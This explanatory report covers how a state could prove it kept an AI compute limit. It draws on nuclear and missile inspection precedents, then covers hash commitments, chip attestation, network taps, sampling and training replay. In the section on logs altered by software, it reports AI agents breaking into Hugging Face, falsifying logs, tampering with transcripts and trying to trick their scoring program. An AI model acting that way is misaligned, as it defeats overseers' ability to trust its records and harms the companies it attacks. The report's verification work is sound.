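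The harder task was to establish how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever made. An enrichment plant does not create or destroy uranium-235, the useful form of the metal. It only concentrates some of it in the product and leaves the rest in the waste, so the quantities have to balance. If F is the weight of uranium fed into the plant, the weight of the product P is

P = F × (x_feed − x_waste) / (x_product − x_waste),

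where each x is the share of uranium-235. With illustrative round numbers, 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), a product of 90% and waste of 0.30% give about 458 kilograms of product. If the waste really contained 0.35%, the figure would be about 403 kilograms. An error of a twentieth of a percentage point in measuring the waste would thus hide or invent 55 kilograms, roughly what one of South Africa's bombs contained.

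The agency's first balance showed discrepancies, and the inspectors went back to the plant's operating records. In 1993 they concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared stock. They found no indication that the list was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme survived. Governments broadly accepted this, and South Africa has since served as a model of nuclear disarmament.

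The records were convincing partly because plant staff had made them year by year to run the plant, long before anyone planned to show them to foreigners. It mattered even more that South Africa did not control which evidence the inspectors used. They compared its file on six bombs with the enrichment plant's output, the uranium on hand and employees' memories. A false account, such as one that left out a seventh bomb, would have had to agree with all of these.

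South Africa revealed how it had organised, produced and dismantled its weapons, but this did little harm because the government had already given them up. It had also destroyed most of the design documents, which made the history harder to check but kept the designs from spreading, and the IAEA did not publish the size of the uranium stock. A state whose clusters still serve customers and armed forces has far more to lose from such openness.

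### Iraq's missing proof of destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared some, but that summer it secretly destroyed many of the others, apparently to hide that it had ever had them. When it admitted this the following year, it could not give the inspectors adequate records of what it had destroyed, where, and in what quantities.

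Iraq's missiles were easier to account for than its anthrax. The Soviet Union had supplied 819 missiles, which gave inspectors an outside figure to start from, and engines and other metal parts survive an explosion. By the end of 1998 the inspectors could account for all but two. They could not do the same for the anthrax. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed what remained in 1991, but it had grown the anthrax itself, so there was no supplier's list to check, and liquid poured into the ground years earlier leaves little to measure. Hans Blix, who led the inspections in 2003, told the Security Council that Iraq had offered no convincing evidence of the destruction.

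Iraq did try to make up for the missing records. It submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002, named people who had taken part in the destruction, dug up bomb fragments and proposed soil tests. Most of this came more than ten years after the events, from a government that had denied until 1995 that it had a biological weapons programme. That year Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents on a farm and claimed that Kamel had hidden them. After that, inspectors could reasonably suspect that any missing record was hidden elsewhere.

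The United States and Britain did not accept Iraq's account and invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search for the weapons, found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological ones in 1991 and 1992. It also heard that scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been afraid to tell anyone. Iraq had been telling the truth when it denied the central charge of keeping stockpiles, but it had no record made at the time of the destruction, which was the one kind of evidence that could have shown this.

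Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, observe that the full information came out only as a result of war. They also note that the inspecting bodies disagreed. The last head of the first UN commission stressed Iraq's failure to comply, as did Blix to a lesser degree, while the head of the IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections, stressed compliance. One explanation they consider is that Iraq became more open about its nuclear programme after Kamel's defection. If so, better evidence helped where Iraq could supply it.

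The inspections also compromised Iraq's secrets. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which lent some support to Iraq's long-standing complaint of spying. Iraq did not behave as an honest state would, but its case shows how a true claim can be doubted. The inspectors reasonably assumed that a bureaucratic state would have kept records of destroying its most important weapons, so the missing records looked much more incriminating than they were.

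### A Russian missile canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres. The treaty no longer offered a way to check, because it allowed inspections for only ten years after both sides had destroyed their existing missiles. Koch and her co-authors regard the ten-year limit as a mistake.

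In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry invited foreign military attachés and journalists to an exhibition hall near Moscow. It showed them a launcher and the canister used to transport and fire the 9M729, next to the canister of an older missile that the treaty allowed. A general said the new canister was about half a metre longer because the missile had a heavier warhead and better guidance, and that the extra weight had slightly reduced its range. The ministry did not show the missile itself. The United States and several of its allies stayed away.

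The United States objected that nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its canister. Range depends on the fuel, the engine and the weight of the warhead, and Russia would have had the same canister to display whether the missile flew 480 kilometres or 2,000. The exhibition therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it failed the relevance test. It would have failed the selection test too, because the defence ministry had chosen everything on display. Outside measurement of the missile's fuel capacity, or complete records of its flight tests, would have been much more direct evidence of its range.

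American officials said that Russia had first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some other kinds of missile, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. They too kept their evidence secret, presumably because publishing the tracking data would have revealed how they collect it. NATO governments supported the accusation, but the public had to decide which side to believe without seeing the evidence of either.

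Russia gained almost nothing from the exhibition, which revealed very little, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is correct, the American charge was true, and the exhibition was the sort of defence that a guilty state can make without exposing itself.

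### What carries over to computing

Inspectors in the older cases could look for containers, rock walls, uranium or missile engines. A finished computation leaves very little to find. The next job overwrites the chips' memory, and a processor that trained a forbidden model looks like one that answered customers' questions. If inspectors reach the imagined site a month after the alleged run, they will find 10,000 working chips whether or not the run took place. Idle racks would not prove the owner's innocence either, because a data hall has nothing comparable to the bare walls at Kumchang-ri, which were evidence about the past.

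A search for the forbidden model would have the same weakness as the search of the Yinhe, because the accused could have removed the evidence beforehand, and a model is much easier to remove. Getting rid of 24 shipping containers while foreign warships were watching would have been hard. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a coin. Even if inspectors searched every disk in the building and found no such file, the rival could still say that somebody had copied it and deleted the original. The search would therefore be poor evidence that the training run never took place, even though it would be good evidence that the file was not there that day.

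A model that the owner does hand over has some of the canister's weakness, because its file reveals the number of weights but not the number of training tokens. The declared run described earlier, with 20 billion weights, stayed just under the limit. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the limit, and produced a file of the same size. The owner would therefore need training records as well as the model.

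South Africa is the most useful precedent, because its accounts had to agree with one another and with physical quantities. Compute accounting has a similar logic, with chip-hours in place of the uranium fed into a plant. But an inspector can measure the uranium-235 left in a plant's waste years later, while an unused chip-hour leaves nothing to measure. The accused state can replace that physical check only with records, and the best are those it does not control. The electricity company's meter readings could serve the same purpose as the Soviet missile figures did in Iraq, although they can confirm only how heavily the site was used, not what it was used for.

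An innocent operator may well have deleted the rest, so missing records are not suspicious in themselves. Data centres produce huge volumes of logs and routinely delete them to save space. Contracts or privacy laws may require them to delete what customers typed, and a developer that abandons a failed training run has little reason to keep copies of the unfinished model. If the operator in the imagined case deletes its job logs after 30 days and the accusation arrives on day 90, then, much like Iraq, it can truthfully describe what happened but has almost no evidence from the time to support its account. Writing a detailed reconstruction would not help much, because a guilty operator could write one too.

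Keeping the files is not enough either, because the owner of a computer can usually change a log and its date together, whereas few people could refinish a tunnel unnoticed. Even a complete and honest digital record is therefore weak evidence unless someone outside the operator's control received a fingerprint of it before the dispute began.

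## Records made before the accusation

A fingerprint sent out in time can, with little effort, rule out almost any later change to a digital record. It cannot ensure that the record was accurate to begin with, which is much harder to guarantee because it depends on who or what made the record.

### Fixing a record with a hash

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 32 bytes. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

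A state can use these properties to commit itself to a record without showing it. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site hashes the day's job log every night and sends the 32-byte hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, to the verifier, while the log stays on site. If an accusation arrives three months later, the operator shows the log to inspectors, who hash it and compare the result with the hash the verifier already holds. If the two match, the log has not changed since that night.

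The operator adds a long random number to each log entry before hashing it. Without that number, if an entry could only be "training" or "inference", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched. The rules should allow only one commitment for each machine and period, because otherwise the operator could commit to several versions and later show the most convenient one. The verifier should also sign a receipt for every hash, so that it cannot later deny having received the hash.

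Inspectors may need to see only one hour of one chip's work. A tree of hashes, or Merkle tree, lets the operator reveal that hour alone. The operator hashes every entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which it sends to the verifier. To open one entry, the operator shows it with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the inspectors recompute the path to the top and check that it ends in the hash the verifier received. The imagined site had 14.4 million chip-hours in 60 days. A tree with one entry for each would have 24 levels, so the operator could open any chip-hour by adding 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, and reveal nothing about the others.

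Commitments require very little trust, since each side can check the hashes itself. But they prove only that a record has not changed since its hash arrived. An operator planning a banned run could commit to a false log from the start.

### Logs that software has altered

An honest operator may also have false logs, because its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) can falsify them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the incident with another non-profit, Redwood Research. METR found that the agents had researched how to tamper with the transcripts of their work, and that one technique for faking records of their tool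 use had succeeded. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) links the tampering to the agents' attempts to trick the program that scored them.

Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*, which draws on OpenAI's report, gives a more reassuring account, in which the deception did not affect the final logs human reviewers saw. Both accounts may be right, since a false entry in an agent's transcript may not reach a log stored elsewhere. Even so, a government could hand over a falsified log in good faith if software on the cluster had altered it. The record would be much more convincing if it came from a source that neither the operator nor the cluster's software could control.

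### Signatures from the chips

The AI chips could make the record themselves. Many modern chips can sign statements about what they are and what software they run, a feature known as attestation. It works roughly like this:

1. The maker places a secret key inside the chip, where the owner should not be able to read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows it to load only approved system software, and the chip hashes what it loads.
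3. The verifier sends a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, which shows that the statement is not an old one.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate.

A related feature, confidential computing, protects a program and its data while the chip processes them, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change them. Two parties can agree on a program, each supply secret data to it, and receive only the result, with a signature confirming that the agreed program produced it. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore among the chip designers that have built or announced versions. They also mention a pilot in which the British government's AI Security Institute used the technology for confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

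Baker and colleagues would extend attestation to whole workloads. Each chip would sign certificates connecting a trained model to the code and data that produced it, and each output to the model and input it came from. Secure boot might also prevent the owner from skipping or deleting certificates. A complete set would give the owner of the imagined site nearly ideal evidence, because it would show what the site's chips had been doing in every hour of the 60 days. So far, developers have released only a limited version of such certificates.

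But a valid signature by itself proves only that somebody used a certain chip's key. It proves what the chip ran only if the maker designed the chip well, protected the keys and did not help its own government to cheat. The rival will doubt all three if the maker is a company in the accused state. It may trust a maker from its own country more, but the accused state then has to worry about hidden functions in the chips.

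The owner also has the machines in its own building. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which researchers, some working alone on small budgets, defeated the hardware security of leading companies. In 2026, Cankaya still thought it unlikely, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, that hardware would soon be fully secure against a capable state with physical access. Makers often cannot fix such flaws with an update, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

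According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, confidential computing on recent Nvidia chips can already be used on a limited scale to support claims about low-sensitivity work. The group expects a system for the most sensitive work to need serious investment and perhaps a few years of intense effort. Chip signatures may therefore be good evidence when the suspect is a private company whose government is helping the inspectors, but they are much weaker evidence when the suspect is the government itself.

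### Taps at the edge of the site

A network tap is a separate device that copies the data crossing a cable, so its record does not depend on the AI chips reporting accurately. Taps are common outside AI. According to Cankaya, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 such devices to capture and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Suppose a customer sends a question to the imagined site:

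1. The question arrives in encrypted form. A gateway at the edge of the site decrypts it and passes it on.
2. On its way to the chips the question crosses the tap, and later the answer crosses it in the other direction.
3. The tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. It does not interpret what they contain.
4. Only the hashes go to the verifier, through a separate optical fibre. Both sides record when each hash arrives.
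5. The owner keeps the readable traffic, known as the plaintext, on the site. It also keeps an index of which questions and answers belong to which hash.

The verifier has a long series of numbers that reveal almost nothing, so it cannot tell whether a stretch of traffic was a conversation or a file transfer. In Cankaya's version, the owner may publish general labels to help the verifier choose what to examine. The verifier can check a label whenever the owner opens the traffic behind it.

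The two sides must agree in advance how much traffic goes into each hash. One hash for a whole month would take up almost no space, but the owner would have to reopen the whole month's traffic for any check. One hash for every packet would allow very precise checks but might expose customers' data. An AI model chooses its words from about 200,000 tokens, so if each packet held a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash every possibility and compare the results with the recorded hashes to read the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised machine could, within a month, recover sensible text of fewer than about seven tokens. They suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each packet, and they expect the problem to disappear if each hash covers 100 packets.

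Storage should be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues make deliberately wasteful assumptions of 2,000 tokens a second from each chip and 200 bytes sent for every token. At those rates, the 6,000 inference chips in the earlier example would send out about 12 petabytes in 60 days, enough to fill some 450 large hard drives costing about €220,000 at the price they quote. Privacy may be a greater obstacle than cost. The owner has to keep customers' questions and answers for as long as it may want to prove its innocence, even where privacy rules require it to delete them sooner. The agreement would have to resolve this conflict, because a hash is useless as a defence once the owner has deleted the plaintext.

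### Devices from both sides

The tap handles one state's secrets on behalf of another, so the two states need a way to work with electronics they do not trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet a common design, oversee its manufacture, scan the devices and take apart a random sample. Cankaya doubts this would be enough, because nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

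In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, each side therefore relies only on its own devices and uses them to check the other's. The verifier trusts the hashing device. A splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the owner an identical copy of everything the device sends. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together so that light passes into both. The owner hashes its copy of the traffic and confirms that the results agree. A hostile device might still hide signals in the timing or other properties of the light, so the owner's equipment receives the hashes and sends them out again on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the owner passed them on unchanged. The two sides only have to agree that the simple optical parts are sound, which they can check by inspecting them.

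Network traffic also contains some arbitrary values, which an owner could use to send hidden messages. The device therefore overwrites them with random numbers, but whoever chose those numbers could hide messages in them too. To prevent this, each side commits to a number by sending its hash, and both reveal their numbers only after the hashes are sent. The device combines the numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. The result is random if either side chose its number at random.

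These arrangements are more convincing to rival states than a chip maker's signature, because neither state has to trust the other or a company under the other's influence. They still require guards and sensors around the building so that no information bypasses the taps. Cankaya also expects the owner's servers to give off radio and power-line signals that somebody has to monitor or suppress.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two practical efforts. Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test bed in which a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes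 the results, including the failures. Even a successful pilot on one rack would fall far short of showing that a national system could withstand attack by a state.

### What the traffic can prove

Taps at the edge of a site record what data went in and out and when, but they do not directly show what the chips did in between. If someone trained a forbidden model and kept it on site, the traffic would contain no copy of it. Cankaya and colleagues say their outer taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, and only indirectly to prevent the work itself.

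The record can still support the accused state's claim about its site. Because it contains the questions and answers, the verifier can estimate how much inference they required and use that figure in its compute accounting. If an owner claimed that 6,000 chips had served customers, but the taps had recorded only enough traffic for 3,000, the owner would have to explain what the other 3,000 had been doing.

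Taps further inside the site would reveal more. For inference clusters, Cankaya suggests tapping the boundary around each group of a few hundred chips. Like the 128-chip groups described earlier, a group of 300 H100s working at 40% of peak could not complete the banned run alone in 60 days. A secret run would need several groups, and the corrections they exchanged would cross the taps in volumes very unlike those of customers' conversations. Lawful training needs a wider boundary, or taps on the very fast links between the chips. According to Baker and colleagues, the most complete taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

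Cankaya also proposes an optional check on the chips' memory. A device sends a server unpredictable queries about data the server is supposed to hold, and measures whether the answers arrive too slowly to have come from local memory. This could confirm that a certain model was loaded at a certain time, although Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

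A dishonest owner might also hide information in the AI's answers, because checkers cannot always reproduce an answer exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, someone could use this method to smuggle a large model out of a site with 200,000 chips in under three days. They expect that replaying the answers exactly would remove most of the room for hiding information.

### Opening a random sample

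Once the hashes of the traffic have arrived, the verifier picks intervals at random to inspect, because opening all the traffic would be expensive and expose far more secrets than necessary. The owner then supplies the plaintext for those intervals to a sealed evaluation room on the site, where equipment checks it against the hashes and replays the work. The owner cannot predict which intervals will be chosen or change the record after sending the hashes, so it has to keep the whole record accurate.

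The earlier calculation with 50 chip-hours also works here. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false interval is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose the owner falsified 2% of the intervals, about the share of the site's peak capacity that a run of 10^24 FLOP would need. Then 150 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval, and 228 checks would have about a 99% chance. If innocent owners always passed the 228 checks, a clean result would be about 100 times as likely for an innocent owner as for this one, and would reduce a 30% probability of guilt to about 0.4%.

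The same 228 checks are enough for a record of a million intervals or a billion, so the verifier can check a smaller share of the record at a large site. Smaller hidden runs require many more checks. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take up about 0.05% of the site's work at realistic speeds, and the verifier would need almost 6,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a falsification that small.

The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every false interval it opens. If it recognised only half of them, it would need 299 checks instead of 149 to reach 95% in the 2% case. The formula also assumes that a state can hide a run only by falsifying the record. If secret work left no trace in the traffic, every opened interval could be genuine. Sampling can confirm that the recorded work is real, but the verifier still has to compare the total recorded work with what the chips could have done.

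An innocent owner has another reason to be careful with the formula, because disks fail and files go missing. In Cankaya's design, an owner who cannot produce plaintext that matches a hash fails the challenge. If ordinary faults affected one interval in a thousand, about 20% of innocent owners would fail at least one of 228 checks. Allowing a single failure would let about 98% of them pass, but it would also raise the share of owners who pass after falsifying 2% of their records from about 1% to about 6%. More checks, with a suitable allowance for faults, would improve both figures. So would keeping a second copy of the plaintext, which costs little compared with the chips.

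### When nobody kept such records

The first accusation may come before any state has installed a tap or sent a hash. The accused state would then have to rely on whatever records survive, and others probably hold the best of them.

The electricity company's readings show only how heavily the site was used. A banned run on 480 of the 10,000 chips might not be noticeable in the total. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify workloads from power use alone if a state were trying to deceive the verifier. They consider it more feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code and can learn what each kind of job's power use looks like. An accused state could still offer this by rerunning its inference software and simulations under observation, so that the verifier could compare their power use with the old readings.

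Job schedulers, the programs that assign work to chips, usually record who started each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. These logs are much more informative than a power bill. A run that occupied the whole site for three days, or 480 chips for two months, should appear as one or more very large jobs. But the owner controls the logs, and someone planning a secret run could have given it an innocent name. The logs are more useful if older backups exist outside the owner's control, or if the cluster's users kept their own notes of when their jobs ran.

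Invoices are useful evidence because customers keep copies. If 6,000 chips served paying customers for 60 days, they provided 8.64 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the customers would have paid about $17 million, and the verifier could look for these payments in their accounts. Foreign customers with independent auditors would be especially helpful. An invoice shows only that somebody paid for computing, so the verifier would have to ask the customer what it received. Classified simulations for the state's own weapons laboratory may have produced no invoice that outsiders could check.

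Inspectors can also interview employees, who may remember what the files no longer show. Developing a large model typically involves hundreds of people, according to Baker and colleagues, and so many people would find it difficult to maintain a false story if inspectors questioned them separately. The inspectors could ask engineers which jobs ran in a certain week and compare the answers with the scheduler's log. Agreed limits on the questions would protect secrets. Scher and Thiergart note the strong precedent for interviews and whistleblower programmes in verification, but Baker and colleagues call their reliability unclear, because it depends on how many people know the truth and how loyal they are. Employees who fear their government may protect a lie, so their silence is weak evidence of innocence. The accused state can make the interviews more credible by letting the inspectors choose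 whom to question and by guaranteeing that nobody will suffer for their answers.

These records may be stronger evidence together than any one of them is alone. Suppose power readings, scheduler logs, invoices and interviews are each twice as likely to support the owner's account if the owner is innocent than if it is guilty. If they are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 16, and a 30% probability of guilt falls to about 3%. If all four repeat a story that one office prepared, the ratio stays at 2 and the probability falls only to about 18%. The verifier should therefore obtain the records directly from the electricity company, the customers and the staff.

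It should also decide for itself which records to request. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, limited it to one week of an episode that lasted about two months, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR's report revealed a good deal, but it could not rule out misconduct in the weeks it did not cover. The researchers also used AI models to help analyse the agents' behaviour, and METR's chief scientist said the models often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily.

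On the day it is accused, an innocent state can at least keep its position from getting worse by suspending all routine deletion, hashing every surviving log and sending the hashes to the verifier. The accuser could still claim that the logs were altered before that day, but not after it. The state can also ask its electricity company, customers and cloud providers to preserve their copies before it knows which details the accuser will question. That would make it harder for the accuser to argue later that the state fitted the evidence to the charge.

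## Checking a training record by replay

A verifier can test whether a hashed training record is true by rerunning part of the recorded training and checking whether it produces the same model. In our example, a rival suspects that the state's declared run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP exceeded the limit. Replay would help the state because a verifier can't tell from the file of its 20-billion-weight model how many tokens the developer used.

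### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how rival states could use such records. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train.) The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the code and settings, the training data in the order of use, and copies of the model saved at intervals. These copies, or checkpoints, divide the run into segments. The scheme then works as follows:

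1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip makes a hash of the weights in the chip's memory and stores it.
2. Inspectors visit a random sample of the chips and collect the stored hashes.
3. For every hash they find, the owner names the training run it came from and hands over hashes of that run's transcript.
4. The owner loads the transcript itself into a neutral cluster, which both sides trust and which has no connection to the outside.
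5. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes, re-runs some segments and reports whether they lead to the recorded results. It can then check whether the run kept to the rules.

The chip's hash ties the transcript to a computation that ran on real hardware. In a large run, each chip holds only part of the model, but that part contains millions of numbers or more. Those numbers depend on all the training up to that moment. Shavit thinks it plausible that it would be very hard for an owner to construct a different, legitimate-looking run that ends in the same numbers.

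Inspectors would need to check only a small share of the chips. If each chip saved a hash every ten days on average, Shavit's formula gives a 90% chance of catching a large run at the 10,000-chip site after inspecting about 119 chips. This assumes a run of at least twice the limit, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because a hash saved before the run reached the limit would not show that it broke the limit. Shavit also estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 230 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021.

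Besides the FLOP count, replay on the neutral cluster could let the verifier check what kind of data the developer used and how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and test what the finished model can do. Scher and Thiergart likewise think partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a training run. In 2024, they estimated that logging weights on chips was one to five years away.

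The replay step comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling who trained a model. Someone who steals a model has no reason to forge a training record if the forgery costs more than honest training, but a state hiding a banned run might spend more, and it could base its forgery on the true record. Shavit therefore needed a stricter test and left its design as an open problem. He noted that other researchers had forged transcripts that passed the checks in early schemes.

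### Fixing the starting point and the data order

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this problem. Its first tool limits the developer's freedom in setting up a run by having a computer generate the random starting weights and data order from a short number called a seed. A developer who could choose these freely would have more ways to construct a false history.

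Choi and colleagues therefore calculate the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of training data, and r is a random number that the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. If the developer changed a single letter in the data, the seed would change, and with it all the starting weights and the whole order. The verifier can recalculate the seed from the hashes of the data and check that the run began where it should have.

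This check also lets the accused state show that the run did not start from an already trained model. If the first checkpoint contains exactly the random weights that the seed produces, no earlier training can be hidden in it.

### A test based on brief overfitting

Their second tool uses a side effect of training. A model predicts data it has just trained on slightly better than similar data it has never seen, which is a form of overfitting. Choi and colleagues measure this for a piece of data d and a checkpoint W:

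M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model trained on d during a segment, M should jump between the checkpoint before that segment and the one after it. Measuring M requires only inference, so the verifier can test every segment this way and reserve re-running, which takes more compute, for a few.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, for which the research group EleutherAI had published checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. On average, the models overfitted most to a segment's data at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and the effect then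 faded. The effect was clearer in the larger models but weaker towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

The verifier can use the jump to test whether the developer kept to the declared order. It takes a sample of data from the segment and counts how many pieces show a larger jump than the median for all the training data. If the declared order is false, about half of them should, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so by chance less than 0.2% of the time. A count that high is therefore evidence that the developer kept to the declared order.

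The test was good at detecting when a developer had skipped some of the declared training data. Choi and colleagues simulated segments with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data skipped. With a sample of only 1% of the data, the test consistently distinguished even the 5% case from honest training.

A rival worried about a FLOP limit fears instead that the developer trained on more data than it declared. The overfitting test cannot detect this, because the verifier cannot test data it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% program code from another source, the test showed no difference. But the weights had moved suspiciously far during the segment, and re-running it on only the declared data produced a visibly different checkpoint.

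Choi and colleagues warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could still escape detection. This matters less for a limit on FLOP than for a ban on certain data. To pass 10^24 FLOP, the developer in the example would have needed at least 25% more tokens than it declared. If it had spread them evenly, almost any segment the verifier re-ran should give a result that doesn't match the record. A forbidden data set, however, might be small enough to hide in a few segments.

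The tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run, not counting any re-running. For each segment, the verifier makes four sets of loss measurements, each on 1% as much data as the segment contains. Measuring loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same data, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3.

The seed method requires the developer to have the data before training starts, so it does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own data. The experiments were also small. By the 6 × N × D rule, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of the limit in the example. Choi and colleagues present their tools as a first proposal and do not claim to cover every possible attack.

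### Newer tests

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (September 2026) reported a system that checks a training run while it is in progress. After every update, the system records fingerprints of the weights and the data, and it repeats a random 1% of the updates to see whether they give the same result. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training took up to 19% longer, and the system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to corrupt a model. In their comparison, the overfitting test of Choi and colleagues was unreliable for added data, which agrees with the 2023 result.

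Shavit had argued that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. This system's overhead is up to 19%, which would add about eight days to a six-week run. Its security also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for their purpose of making scientific papers more trustworthy, but a rival is unlikely to assume that a government couldn't do it.

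Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, followed in November with a test on much smaller networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In 2,700 runs, they tried to find false training records either by looking for unusual statistics or by re-running randomly chosen segments. None of the statistical methods they tried could tell fabricated runs from honest ones, but re-running segments caught the fabricated runs about as often as the sampling formula predicts. This is good evidence that a verifier should not replace replay with statistics, at least on networks of that size.

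The combined checks rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the network. Because an honest developer can fail, the verifier should respond to a first failure by testing again.

### Why an honest replay can differ

A replay can fail to match an honest training record because chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they divide huge sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions can vary from one run to the next. The differences grow as training continues, so two honest runs with identical data end with different weights.

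The usual remedy is to re-run only short segments and accept a small difference between the replayed and recorded checkpoints. Choi and colleagues measure this difference relative to how far the model's weights moved during the segment. The verifier can set a fair tolerance by re-running honest segments several times to see how much the results vary. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, this variation was small compared with the effect of undeclared data. A looser tolerance rejects fewer honest records but leaves more room for small falsifications.

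Exact repetition would remove the compromise. Cankaya describes a system called Verde, which fixes the order of the calculations and uses a more precise number format, FP32. It produced bit-for-bit identical results when running language models on several types of Nvidia chip. But AI chips are usually much slower in FP32 than in the formats developers prefer for large runs. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training done by someone else, still describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training software tuned for speed.

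Liu and Sharma's system captures the compiled program that carries out an update and runs it again on the same machine. This makes the result easier to repeat, but gives up the independence of a neutral cluster. A neutral cluster has its own problems, since it may need the same type of chip as the original run, and rivals may find it hard to agree on a cluster. If the accused state trained the model on chips of its own design, the verifier would have to trust those chips or find others that give close enough results. Shavit expects maintaining compatible clusters to be quite challenging.

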